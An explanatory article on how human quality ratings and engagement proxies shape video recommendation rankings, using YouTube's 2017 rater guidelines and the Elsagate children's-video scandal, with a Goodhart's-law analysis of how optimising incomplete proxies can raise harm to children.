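# Quality ratings as a proxy objective in video recommendation, and their conflict with child safety

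## How human ratings enter a video recommendation system

A recommendation system is software that chooses what to show each person without waiting for them to search. On a video platform, it fills the home page, the suggestions beside a playing video and the feed of short clips. YouTube reported in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) that recommendations account for more viewing on its platform than either channel subscriptions or search.

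A video recommendation system works by maximising a number, but most of what people want from it is hard to express as a number. For example, a parent wants a child not to see frightening or sexualised videos, and a viewer wants an evening well spent. Such aims, whether the platform's or society's, are the target. Engineers instead optimise a proxy, which is something they can measure, such as clicks or minutes watched.

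A quality rating is a score that a person gives a video, or a model's prediction of that score. Like a click, it is a proxy, though it looks more trustworthy because somebody has formed a judgement. Raters answer only the question that the platform asks, which can be a poor one. In 2017, YouTube's written guidelines led its paid raters to score disturbing children's videos as high quality because the production was good.

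### Selecting and ranking

YouTube holds billions of videos, too many to score each time somebody opens the app, so it recommends videos in two stages. Candidate generation quickly picks a short list, and ranking puts it in order. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a separate deep-learning model for each stage. Candidate generation can be rough because it only has to select videos. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says the short list usually has a few hundred items. The system then predicts how the viewer will respond to each item, essentially, in Narayanan's account, from how similar people responded to similar items.

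*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a paper by engineers at Google, breaks the process down further. Once the system has its candidates, a multitask model (one network that makes several predictions at once) estimates how the viewer would respond to each, including the chance of a click and the watch time after it. A formula merges these estimates into a single ranking score, which the system uses to order the candidates. A last step adjusts the order for other purposes, such as variety.

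Newer technology has changed the components of these systems more than their overall design. *PLUM* (He, Heldt et al., 2025) reports that YouTube selects candidates with an adapted language model, which generates short codes that stand for videos. *Tokens are All You Need* (Li, Yuan et al., 2026) still describes separate retrieval and ranking models in production there. Both stages use proxies. The language model learns from videos that viewers clicked, and a "handcrafted reward" for each click governs how likely that click is to enter the training data. A video that scores badly on the proxy at the retrieval stage may never reach ranking.

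### One number per video

The simplest way to merge several predictions is a weighted sum, and the best-known example comes from TikTok. In December 2021 the New York Times columnist Ben Smith described an internal document, "TikTok Algo 101", that an employee had leaked. It contained this formula:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

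The Times did not define the terms, but their meaning is fairly clear. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) write the same expression in standard notation in *Choosing the Right Weights*. P(like), P(comment) and P(play) are the probabilities that this viewer will like, comment on and play the video, and E(playtime) is the expected time the viewer will spend on it. Each V is a weight, which *What Makes TikTok Tick* interprets as the value the company places on that kind of behaviour. On this reading, the total estimates what TikTok gains by showing the video to that person.

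The ranking of videos can depend on the weights, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a like is worth 10 points, a comment 20 (whether outraged or delighted), a second of playtime 0.1 and a play 1. Video A has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a comment, an expected playtime of 30 seconds and an 80% chance of being played, so its score is 1 + 0.2 + 3 + 0.8 = 5.0. Video B has a 2% chance of a like, a 10% chance of a comment, an expected playtime of 20 seconds and a 90% chance of being played, so it ranks higher with 0.2 + 2 + 2 + 0.9 = 5.1. If a comment were worth only 10 points, A would rank higher, by 4.9 to 4.1, for the same videos and viewer.

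A TikTok spokesperson confirmed that the document was authentic, Gizmodo reported. According to the document, its equation is "highly simplified" but follows the same logic as the real one. Julian McAuley, a computer scientist who reviewed the document for the Times, called the method "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff," as quoted in FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021).

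Employees usually choose the weights. Milli and colleagues find that they rely on user surveys, their own judgement and A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users a changed system and compare them with everyone else. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, for example, it gave each of them five times the weight of an ordinary thumbs-up. The company's internal evidence later linked the heavy weight on the angry face to more misinformation and toxicity.

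A rating can enter such a sum as one more term, the predicted rating times a weight. YouTube has gone further and replaced its hand-designed formula with a learned one. In the system that Wu and colleagues built, a small neural network takes in the behaviour predictions along with facts about the viewer and the video, and orders the candidates by

p(click) / (p(click) + p(abandon)) × lift

The fraction is the chance that a viewer who stops at this video clicks it rather than leaving the page. Lift is the reward the platform can expect from then on if the viewer clicks, minus the reward it can expect if the viewer leaves, which isn't zero because people who leave one page often come back through another. The main reward is viewers' satisfaction with what they watch. In A/B tests, the first version beat the old formula by 0.21% on a measure of long-term satisfaction, and the fraction, which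 the engineers added later, brought another 0.66%, both small percentages of a very large amount of viewing. The whole score now estimates future satisfaction, so any fault in how YouTube measures satisfaction directly affects the order of the list.

### YouTube's move from clicks to valued watchtime

YouTube settled on satisfaction after discarding several simpler proxies. In 2008 it ranked videos by popularity and showed the most popular ones on a single "Trending" page, which few people watched. Clicks were a better measure of individual tastes. By 2011, however, YouTube had learned that a click often showed only that the title and thumbnail were appealing. It gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights who clicks on video after video of people talking about the match in their bedrooms. Ranking by clicks would treat each of those videos as a success, even though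 the fan never found the highlights.

In March 2012 YouTube began using watch time to choose suggested videos. It extended the change to search later that year and summed up the results as "less clicking, more watching". Views fell by 20% at once, a loss the company accepted. Since the site's videos and audience had not changed overnight, the drop gives some idea of how much clicks and watch time can differ as proxies for the same target. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), YouTube told creators that the old design had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, giving the example of cleavage in the thumbnail. It argued that people who watch for longer are happier with what they find and bring creators more revenue. YouTube also credited each video with the viewing that followed it, so the length of the whole session counted. Watch time grew by 50% a year in the years that followed, according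 to a YouTube figure reported in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*.

Watch time is also a flawed proxy. Cristos Goodrow, the YouTube engineer who wrote the 2021 account, admits he has stayed up late watching random videos when a language lesson would have been a better use of the evening. To address this problem, YouTube introduced "valued watchtime". It gives some viewers a satisfaction survey, in which they rate a video they have just watched from one to five stars, and counts the time only if the rating is four or five. YouTube also asks viewers who give a high or very low rating why they chose it.

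Most people never answer a survey about most of what they watch, so YouTube trained a model on the answers it has to predict what everyone else would have said. Engineers test the model by comparing its predictions with real answers kept out of the training data. This test measures how well the model predicts survey answers, but it cannot show whether those answers are a good guide to what viewers want, let alone what parents want.

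Watch time remains part of how YouTube evaluates its recommendation system. Li and colleagues judge changes by "Online Satisfied Engagement", which combines prolonged watch time with positive actions such as likes and saves. They report a site-wide gain of 0.09% from one change to the ranking model as a substantial success. When gains this small count, the composition of the metric strongly affects which changes the engineers keep.

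### Who gives the ratings

Viewers rate videos based on their own experience. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook uses a limited number of these ratings to predict how viewers would rate videos they were not asked about. Each day, Facebook asks viewers in randomly chosen sessions how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5, and collects thousands of answers. Engineers reweight the answers to correct for who received the question and who ignored it, then convert each one to a yes or a no. They use these to train a small model whose inputs include the main ranking model's predictions about likes, watch time and other signals. Because the main model makes those predictions for any viewer and any candidate video, the small model can estimate an answer for pairs Facebook never asked about. Facebook uses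 these estimates in its final ranking formula and to help select candidate videos.

The new model predicted 71.5% of survey answers correctly, compared with 59.5% for the rule of thumb Meta had used before. In an A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Violations of the platform's rules fell by 0.34%. Ratings therefore improved without an increase in violations in this test, although the fall in violations was slight and the survey included no questions about harm.

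Raters are contract workers who score videos against written criteria, not by how much they enjoy them. YouTube asks them whether a video delivers on its promise, what expertise its purpose calls for, what reputation the speaker and channel have, what the main topic is and whether the video is satire. YouTube uses the answers to score a video's "authoritativeness", and it promotes higher-scoring videos in news and information. In a separate task, raters judge whether a video is inaccurate or deceptive, insensitive or intolerant, or capable of causing harm. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility* (2019) notes that one video may receive up to nine opinions.

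The rubric is the one that Google, YouTube's parent company, wrote for its search engine. It ran to 182 pages in September 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025). The two services use the resulting scores differently. In Search, raters typically compare two sets of results side by side, one from the current system and one from a proposed improvement, as Google's *An overview of our rater guidelines for Search* explains. Google's *Search quality rater guidelines update* (2023) repeats that the ratings do not directly influence ranking. YouTube's *External evaluators and recommendations* says the company uses them to "evaluate, train, and improve" its systems. A bad rubric in Search misleads the engineers who choose between versions, and on YouTube it can also affect what the model learns, because the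 ratings are used in training.

Some judgements need a specialist, so YouTube asks medical doctors whether health videos are accurate. Questions of safety go largely to the staff who enforce its content rules, who work separately from the raters. A YouTube witness told Canada's parliament, in a transcript on openparliament.ca, that the company had more than 20,000 people trained in trust and safety. The enforcement staff judge whether a video breaks a rule, which even an accurate, well-made and popular video can do.

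Because no workforce could watch every video, YouTube trains models to reproduce its evaluators' decisions and applies them to the whole site. The method resembles the one for surveys, except that a predicted survey answer is specific to a viewer and a video, while a predicted rater's score depends only on the video and stays the same for every audience. This matters for children because a video that scored well as satire for adults keeps its score when the viewer is seven years old, unless another part of the system intervenes. The models also spread mistakes in the rubric to all the videos that resemble the ones the raters misjudged.

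### Ranking, removal, age restriction and advertising

Ranking is only one of several decisions a platform makes about a video. YouTube removes videos that break its Community Guidelines, the rules on what anyone may upload. An age-restricted video stays up, but viewers who are under 18 or not signed in cannot watch it. Advertising eligibility depends on another set of rules and affects whether the creator earns money from the video. YouTube's *Our Policies* treats the removal of a video and a creator's suspension from the revenue-sharing programme as separate events, each open to appeal.

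These decisions often differ for the same video. "Borderline" videos, which come close to breaking the rules without doing so, stay on the site, but YouTube does not proactively recommend them, and many of them cannot carry advertising. Lowering a video's place in recommendations while leaving it on the platform is called demotion. The troubling case for children is the reverse, such as a brightly animated cartoon with a cruel plot. It may break no rule that a reviewer can point to, qualify for advertisements and hold a small child's attention to the end. If it does, a formula built on watch time will rank it high.

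Facebook's system sets aside posts flagged for rule-breaking before it makes the predictions it uses to rank the rest, according to Meta's *Ranking and content*. Posts that the rules miss or permit therefore reach the ranking formula, which accounts for harm only if engineers have included a measure of it. That measure usually comes from a harm classifier, a model that estimates how likely a video is to belong to a harmful category. YouTube says its first classifiers, for racy and violent videos, date to 2011. In 2016 it began to predict whether videos showed minors in risky situations, and it removed those that did from recommendations.

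### Goals that compete

A platform may want the same list of videos to satisfy viewers, increase watch time, bring in revenue, provide income for creators, keep advertisers' trust, comply with the law and keep children safe. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, include users, creators, the platform and non-users among the stakeholders, and note that their values conflict. Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, reported that a leaked TikTok document gave four goals: "user value", "long-term user value", "creator value" and "platform value". The "ultimate goal" behind these was to add daily active users, which TikTok pursued by optimising time spent in the app and the rate at which people came back. Child safety is not named among the four, though "long-term user value" could be read generously to include it.

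Engagement tends to prevail over the larger goals because, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the system can measure clicks and viewing time, but not the larger goals, when it decides what to show next. The goals are sometimes compatible. Advertisers avoid borderline videos, so each view of one costs YouTube revenue, and demoting tabloid-style videos raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. But YouTube concedes that some people are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, which it does not want to recommend however many stars they get. A young child can be equally satisfied with a video that no parent would choose.

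*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) lists "multiple competing ranking objectives" among the difficulties of the system it describes. One way to handle such objectives is to combine them in a weighted sum, but then enough watch time can outweigh any other term. Wu and colleagues instead formulate YouTube's problem as maximising a primary objective J₁, which they identify as satisfaction, while keeping every secondary objective Jₖ at or above a floor βₖ. Their software approximates this by continually resetting the weights. A change to the model's architecture that had shifted one secondary measure by 13.15% shifted it by only 1.46% after they introduced the software. A floor of this sort would suit child safety well, but Wu and colleagues do not name the secondary objectives.

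## The 2017 case: YouTube raters and disturbing children's videos

Cartoons that began cheerfully and turned cruel were common on YouTube in 2017, and by November they had caused a public scandal. Most critics focused on YouTube's failure to remove them. In late December, BuzzFeed News' *YouTube Has A Massive Child Exploitation Problem* argued that YouTube's own quality ratings could also be helping such videos spread. The reporter, Davey Alba, had obtained screenshots of rating tasks and the raters' 64-page guidelines, and had interviewed 10 current and former raters. YouTube's evaluators now use Google's public guidelines for search instead of the 2017 rubric.

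### Elsagate and Toy Freaks

Internet users named the wave of videos "Elsagate", after Elsa, the heroine of Disney's *Frozen*. Such channels had existed since at least 2014. Their videos put characters that small children know, often used without permission, into violent, sexual or frightening scenes. In one popular genre, adults dressed as Spider-Man and Elsa acted out wordless sketches that a child in any country could follow. One such channel, Webs and Tiaras, had more than 3.7 billion views by late 2016, according to Tubefilter, a trade publication on online video.

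In *Something Is Wrong On the Internet* (2017), the writer and artist James Bridle showed how closely some imitations resembled the originals. In the official Peppa Pig cartoon, a kindly dentist reassures Peppa. Bridle searched for "peppa pig dentist" and found, on the first page of results, a version in which the dentist practically tortures her before she turns into a series of Iron Man robots and dances. In other imitations, Peppa ate her father or drank bleach. Many were obvious parodies, but others had nothing to mark them as imitations.

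Bridle also explained how the videos found an audience. Parents trust a television cartoon because its producers check every episode, but on YouTube anybody could use the same characters and benefit from that trust. Uploaders packed titles with popular search terms, as in "Wrong Heads Disney Wrong Ears Wrong Legs Kids Learn Colors", to get into search results, the sidebar and the autoplay queue. Bridle could not tell how much of this material had been assembled by software, or how many of the views came from bots.

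The scandal also involved channels that filmed real children. The best known was Toy Freaks, on which Greg Chism, a single father, played pranks on his two daughters, both under 10. NBC Boston described videos in which the girls pretended to be infants and spat baby food on each other, and another in which Chism dropped a live frog into their bath, leaving one of them distraught. Toy Freaks had 8 million followers and was the 68th most popular channel on YouTube. Tubefilter reported that Chism's three channels together had over 8 billion views by May 2017. WSHU's *Book Review* (2026) quotes a higher figure, 13 billion between January 2016 and June 2017, from the journalist Jon Ronson's book *The Castle*. YouTube said it had been keeping videos of minors in risky situations out of recommendations since 2016, yet Toy Freaks was still among its largest channels in 2017.

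YouTube closed Toy Freaks in mid-November 2017 and told Tubefilter (2017) that it had recently tightened enforcement of its rules against child endangerment. Police looked into the videos, and Chism faced no criminal charges. The Irish Times' *‘It’s very fraught. I was super fond of Graham Linehan’* (2026), an interview with Ronson, portrays Chism as a father in debt who changed his videos to suit the algorithm. Ronson finds each decision understandable but calls where they led "insane".

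YouTube had already acted against some of this material. In June 2017 it announced that it would remove advertisements from videos in which family characters behaved violently or offensively, even as satire. By 22 November it had removed them from 3 million videos and then another 500,000, according to *5 ways we’re toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube* (Wright, 2017). In the preceding week it had closed more than 50 channels and removed thousands of videos. It had also begun to restrict videos with family characters and mature themes to signed-in adults.

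A week later WBUR's *YouTube Removes Accounts, More Than 150,000 Videos Over Child Exploitation Concerns* (2017) reported that Adidas and Cadbury had pulled back their advertising. Chan's *YouTube Is Hiring Hundreds of People to Help it Fix its Child-Exploitation* (2017) described YouTube's promise, made on 4 December, to have more than 10,000 people policing the site in 2018. All these measures dealt with removal, age restriction, comments and advertising, not with how YouTube scored the videos that stayed up. The raters' guidelines are the main evidence on that scoring.

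### Effort and skill as the measure of quality

The guidelines were version 1.2, dated 26 April 2017. A rater downloaded the file on 19 December, which suggests that YouTube was still using it several weeks into the scandal.

YouTube defined quality as "how much effort or skill was required to produce a video". Raters had to credit a video with high effort and skill if it had post-processing, video editing or sound mixing. The stated purpose of the ratings was to give users a video they would want to watch and to "help decide what video to watch next".

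The definition makes some sense, because someone who edits a video and balances the sound has usually tried to make it watchable, and raters will agree more readily on whether a video contains edits than on whether it is good. But a frightening imitation of Peppa Pig takes about as much animation as a gentle one, so a rater who applied the definition faithfully would score the two alike. BuzzFeed News pointed out that editing and sound mixing were also common in the exploitative children's videos.

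In its guidelines, YouTube used a video as an example of the highest possible rating despite describing it as having "a moaning ‘ahhh’ noise set to jarring music and disturbing images". YouTube justified the rating partly on the grounds that the creator seemed to have animated the video and made its soundtrack alone, which "required effort and care". It also considered the creator an authority who had built a brand around this type of content, with a channel of similar videos and an online store. In support, it quoted the creator's Twitter profile, "I write songs that drive you insane".

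The second reason, expertise, is stranger. Expertise is a useful test for a medical video, because a doctor is more likely than a layperson to be right. Here the test measured only how much of the same material a person had already made and sold, so someone with a long record of disturbing videos counted as an expert in them. Nothing in the BuzzFeed News report indicates that the example was aimed at children, but the worry is that the same reasoning would apply to a children's channel. Toy Freaks would have done well on those criteria, because it had edited videos, a recognisable brand and a large back catalogue.

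Google was using a different standard for web pages at the time. Google's *General Guidelines* (2017), dated 27 July, required raters to give the lowest quality score to any page created to harm users, deceive them, or make money with no attempt to help them. Copied or automatically generated content also received the lowest rating, as did content that promoted hate or violence. Several of these criteria would have fit the videos that Bridle described.

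The web rubric also had gaps. Ratings depended largely on why someone had made a page, and entertainment counted as a helpful purpose, so a rater might have passed a cruel cartoon as entertainment. Still, people at the same company had written a quality scale on which harm could lower the score, so YouTube could have avoided leaving harm out of its definition.

### Separate questions about harm

In separate tasks, YouTube sometimes asked raters whether a video was offensive, upsetting or sexual, but their answers did not change its quality score. One rater said they could flag a disturbing or violent video but would "still have to say it's high quality" if the task called for it. YouTube would then record the video as both high quality and disturbing, and its ranking would depend on how engineers combined the two ratings.

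The questions about sex were the most detailed. Raters sorted videos into porn, "racy but not porn" and "sexually safe", which meant that a video had no sexual content and that a person would be comfortable watching it with family. Yet the guidelines gave "Six Things You Need to Know Before Oral Sex" as an example of a sexually safe video, because it was informative. Another example was "Blind Date Foot Fetish", which shows a brush tickling a pair of feet in close-up. By December, YouTube was showing a warning before the foot video, saying it might be inappropriate for some users, so two parts of the company had judged it differently.

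A rater told BuzzFeed News that many tasks covered sexual content "with no corresponding tasks for violence", and that colleagues felt uneasy about marking videos full of graphic violence as sexually safe. Those labels were accurate about sexual content, but a model trained on them does not learn to recognise violence. Much of the Elsagate material showed violence, such as a dentist torturing a cartoon pig.

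In December, apparently in response to the scandal, YouTube began asking raters directly about children's safety. Raters reported receiving over 100 such tasks in about 10 days. In one, they had to decide whether a video was suitable for children aged 9 to 12 to watch unsupervised on YouTube Kids, the company's app for children. A video was "OK" if most parents of children that age would be comfortable with it. If it was "Not OK", the rater had to pick a reason from sexuality, violence, strong crude language, drugs and imitation, which meant encouraging bad behaviour such as dangerous pranks. The rater who supplied a screenshot of this task had done the job for five years and had not seen such a task before the scandal.

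This question was a much better proxy than the one about effort, since it is roughly what a parent would ask, but the examples undermined it. They listed Taylor Swift's "Bad Blood" music video as Not OK for violence and John Legend's "All of Me" as Not OK for sexuality, while listing play fighting, moderate violence against animals and a light display of blood as OK. The same rater thought the scheme made sense until they reached the examples, then ignored them and decided by whether they would want their own child to see the video. If many raters did this, YouTube was collecting the personal standards of the parents it happened to employ. The age range was also a poor match for the scandal, because Peppa Pig and nursery rhymes appeal to much younger children.

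### Rating against the clock

Raters worked under strict time limits. One called a minute per video "generous", and some videos were hours long. Three raters said the contractor might penalise people who took too long. On a message board, a rater who had just received another warning about working too slowly admitted assigning random scores without watching the videos. Raters could skip a task if the material made them uncomfortable or the video failed to load, and they could opt out of disturbing content altogether, but several feared that skipping too often would lock them out of work.

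Their terms of employment gave them little reason to take that risk. Nearly all the raters BuzzFeed News interviewed worked part-time for a contractor called RaterLabs, which capped their hours at 26 a week and gave no raises or paid leave. Pay in the industry ranged from $10 to $17 an hour. Stories of sudden dismissal by a brief email with no explanation were common. YouTube replied that it tries to choose vendors with a good record on working conditions and that it raises workers' concerns with them.

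The time pressure matters for the quality scores as well as for the workers. Scores assigned at random add noise, which a model can largely average out if it has enough ratings. Snap judgements are worse because they are likely to err in the same direction each time. A rater who watches only the first minute can judge the animation, editing and sound but may miss disturbing content later in the plot. One rater described imitations of Paw Patrol, a cartoon about rescue dogs, in which the characters began to swear, make sex jokes and hurt each other as the video went on.

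The new tasks on children's safety may have been less hurried. One rater spent about seven hours in a day doing more than 50 of them, or roughly eight minutes on each, although a task might have covered more than one video.

Unless a task asked about it, raters who noticed something wrong often had no official way to report it, except when it was child pornography. One rater marked a video as unsafe but could not flag the channel behind it. The rater then reported the channel as an ordinary user would, received a standard acknowledgement and never learned whether YouTube had removed the channel.

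### The dispute over reach

YouTube denied that its raters had the influence the report implied. A spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that the company used search raters to sample and evaluate the site's search results. The spokesperson added that raters did not determine where a video ranked, or whether YouTube removed it, age-restricted it or made it ineligible for advertising.

Bart Selman, a professor of artificial intelligence at Cornell University, agreed that raters did not decide what YouTube allowed, but argued that they still changed a video's "algorithmic reach". Few people look past the first search results, so he reasoned that a low score in effect blocks a video. Jana Eggers, chief executive of the AI company Nara Logics, likewise said that ratings affect the sort order and therefore how many people see a video. If they are right, giving a disturbing video a high score leads more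 people to see it.

Both sides can be partly right. If a model learns from raters' scores, the rubric can influence the whole list even though, as YouTube maintains, no rater has determined any video's rank. The documents don't support Selman's stronger claim about blocking a particular video, but they and other evidence do support the weaker claim that ratings affect ranking through a model. BuzzFeed News reported that YouTube's AI systems used the raters' assessments as part of their data for doing the same work, and YouTube now lists training among the uses of evaluators' feedback. The guidelines also refer to deciding what to watch next, which suggests that ratings play a role in recommendations as well as in search. YouTube did not respond to two further inquiries about how a rater's evaluation would affect a video's ranking.

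Google made a similar claim about its web search. In a 2017 post, it gave its usual assurance that ratings do not set rankings, but added a few lines later that its new rater guidelines would begin to help its algorithms demote low-quality content. According to PPC Land, a Google witness later testified in the American antitrust case against the company that a ranking model called RankEmbed uses raters' scores along with 70 days of search logs. This does not establish how YouTube's systems worked in 2017, but it makes YouTube's denial less reassuring.

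Nobody outside YouTube knows how much the ratings added to any video's audience. BuzzFeed News obtained the rubric but reported no raters' scores for Toy Freaks or other children's channels. It suggested only that the guidelines indicated how such a channel "could have" grown. Engadget's *YouTube's poor AI training led to rise of child exploitation videos* (2017) presented that possible cause as fact in its headline. To test the claim, YouTube would have had to compare recommendations made with and without the quality scores, as in an A/B test.

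The dates are some reason to doubt that this rubric started the wave of disturbing videos. Webs and Tiaras had its 3.7 billion views months before the April 2017 guidelines, and Chism's channels had passed 8 billion within weeks of them. Earlier versions of the guidelines may have defined quality the same way, but BuzzFeed News did not report on them.

Much of the material was also cheap to make. The Register's *Better filters won't cure this* (2017) quoted an explanation that children's videos were one of the few ways to make money from 3D animation, because aesthetic standards were lower and producers could reuse the same character models and recorded movements endlessly. A rubric based on skill should have rated these videos below better-made ones, although even cheap animation involves editing and sound mixing, which counted as effort.

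The videos also had advantages unrelated to raters. Small children watch long compilations to the end, which helped the videos because the system rewards watch time, and the keyword titles brought in searches. Some creators earned tens of thousands of dollars a month. One told BuzzFeed News that "the algorithm is the thing we had a relationship with since the beginning".

Selman also looked beyond the rubric, calling the case one of "value misalignment" between the company's revenue and the good of society, because extreme content spreads better and so brings in more views and money. That account fits the years when the channels grew, but it fits November 2017 less well because the same videos were then driving advertisers away, which gave YouTube a commercial reason to remove them. YouTube did not comment on how it would revise the rating guidelines for its larger workforce, and it introduced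 its separate rubric for children's videos later.

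## Theory: when selecting by a score raises harm

It is uncertain whether YouTube's quality ratings widened the audience for disturbing videos in 2017. Theory cannot settle this, but it can show when choosing videos by a quality score exposes children to more harm. The easiest case to analyse is a fixed set of videos, where the system only decides which ones to recommend and nobody uploads new videos or alters existing ones to earn a better score.

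### A thousand children's videos

Suppose a platform has 1,000 children's videos, 100 of them disturbing, and raters score each one high or low for production quality. Of the 900 harmless videos, 270 score high, or 30%. The platform then recommends only high scorers. The effect on children depends on how many of the 100 disturbing videos also score high:

| Disturbing videos that score high | All high scorers | Disturbing share of recommendations |
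|---|---|---|
| 50 | 320 | 15.6% |
| 30 | 300 | 10.0% |
| 10 | 280 | 3.6% |

If the platform chose videos at random, 10% would be disturbing, so a child who watched 20 recommended videos would see two disturbing ones on average. If it chose by score, the average would be about three with 50 high-scoring disturbing videos and fewer than one with only 10.

The raters can be equally accurate in all three cases, because a high score may mean exactly what the rubric intends, that somebody made the video well. What changes is whether the disturbing videos are better or worse made than the harmless ones. If h is the proportion of disturbing videos that score high and g the proportion of harmless ones, then

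odds among high scorers = odds among all videos × h / g

where the odds are the number of disturbing videos for each harmless one. With 50 high-scoring disturbing videos, h is 50% and g is 30%, so the odds worsen from 1 in 9 to 1 in 5.4. Selecting by the score raises the disturbing share whenever h is greater than g, and an accurate score can fall on either side of that line.

For YouTube in 2017, neither number is public. Toy Freaks suggests a high h, while the cheaply animated channels suggest a low one. The ratio can also differ between parts of a site. Well-made videos might be less disturbing than average across YouTube as a whole but more disturbing than average among cartoons with borrowed characters. *PROXIMA* (2026), a method for checking A/B test metrics, tests for this pattern, in which a proxy correlates well with the target overall but gives the wrong signal for particular groups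 of users. A site-wide average could easily hide a wrong signal for children.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

When 50 disturbing videos score high, the score is a bad guide to safety before anyone uses it. Goodhart's law describes a subtler problem, in which a measure is a good guide until it is optimised. The economist Charles Goodhart made this observation about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

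The regressional form arises because a score reflects the target plus some random error, so a search for the highest scores also favours videos whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose the error in raters' scores varies as much as real quality does, and both follow a bell curve. A video that scores two points above average can then be expected to be only one point better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant say no inexact measure can avoid this effect, but it is more disappointing than harmful, since the chosen videos are still better than most. It is also the easiest form to correct, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of artificial agents, because statisticians can allow for the error. For example, a platform can pull a video's score towards the average when only two people have rated it.

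In the extremal form, a relationship that holds among ordinary videos fails among unusual ones. Manheim and Garrabrant compare it to a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is stronger than the instrument can withstand. Among typical nursery-rhyme videos, those with more cuts and sound effects might be more carefully made. But the video with the most cuts and sound effects could be frantic and unlike any that raters saw when engineers tested the score.

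*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example about text generators that also applies to videos. In the video version, 49% of videos have a true value of 0.9, another 49% have a value of 0.6, and the remaining 2% have a value of 0.4. The last group has a feature that wrongly raises its score, so the three groups score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The correlation between score and value across all videos is almost 0.9, but the highest-scoring videos are the worst. Recommending the top 51% raises the average value from 0.74 to 0.88, whereas recommending only the top 2% lowers it to 0.40.

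Causal failures arise when a measure and a target are correlated because a third factor affects both. For example, careful studios may mix their sound well and check their scripts for cruelty, so good sound predicts a gentle video. If the platform automatically cleaned up the sound of every upload, scores would rise but the videos would be no gentler, and good sound would no longer identify the careful studios. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from language models. Informative answers tend to be long, but rewarding length produces longer answers that are no better.

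In the adversarial form, other people respond to the measure in ways that serve their own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story in which British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras for the reward. Similarly, a creator on a video platform might add editing to a cruel cartoon because editing earns a better score. *CHASE* (2026) studies this kind of adaptation in content ranking.

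If the set of videos is fixed and the platform doesn't change the videos themselves, only the regressional and extremal forms can occur. The extremal form is the more dangerous of the two for a recommender, because recommenders put the highest-scoring videos from a vast catalogue first.

### When the proxy omits part of the target

A production quality score measures only one part of what parents want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that optimising such an incomplete proxy can eventually leave people worse off than they were at the start. Their model describes the world by L attributes, and utility, the overall measure of how good things are, rises with each one. The proxy covers only J of them, where J is smaller than L. A constraint links all the attributes, so past a certain point the system can increase one only by reducing another.

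Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender whose utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so they require the squares of the four attributes to total at most 100. The designers build their proxy from revenue and engagement because measuring diversity is costly and measuring well-being is extremely difficult.

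In an invented example, revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a utility of 16. Raising the proxy (revenue plus engagement) increases utility at first. When all four attributes reach 5, utility is 20, the highest the constraint allows. But the proxy is only 10 at that point, so the system keeps raising it. The proxy peaks at about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and diversity and well-being are zero. Utility is then also about 14.1, lower than at the start.

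As long as any attribute omitted from the proxy is above its minimum, the system can reduce it and raise the proxy by using the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. That outcome is certain to be harmful if attributes have diminishing returns, so that each extra unit adds less utility for the resources it uses, and if some omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere. The loss then occurs regardless of the optimisation method or which attributes the designers choose to include.

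The assumption of shared resources fits a video recommender only in part. Places on a home page and a child's hours are both limited, but replacing a disturbing cartoon with a gentle one need not lower the platform's proxy score. Among the 1,000 videos, 270 are both harmless and high-scoring, enough to fill a home page many times over. A recommender gains by reducing safety only if disturbing videos score better than the harmless ones they displace. If the two kinds score equally well, the disturbing share stays at 10% however long the system runs. In practice, YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos raised watch time, so no such trade-off arose.

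Diminishing returns are easier to accept. A child's third hour of cartoons is worth less than the first, and a parent who would overlook one unpleasant video in a thousand might delete the app at one in ten. A fixed set of videos limits how far safety can fall, since the worst possible feed is one in which every video is disturbing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conclusion that utility can become arbitrarily low therefore does not apply literally, though such a feed would still be worse for a child than a random one.

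The theorem also describes the end of the process, which a real platform may never reach. In the example with invented values, utility is still 18.9 when the proxy is at 90% of its maximum, and utility drops below its starting value only in the last 1%. Engineers can intervene before then. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people are sure to benefit if the designers keep updating the proxy to cover what currently matters most, provided the system moves in small steps and wastes nothing. Another remedy is to hold the omitted attributes constant. For a children's service, that would mean letting watch time rise only as long as the disturbing share did not, which requires somebody to measure that share.

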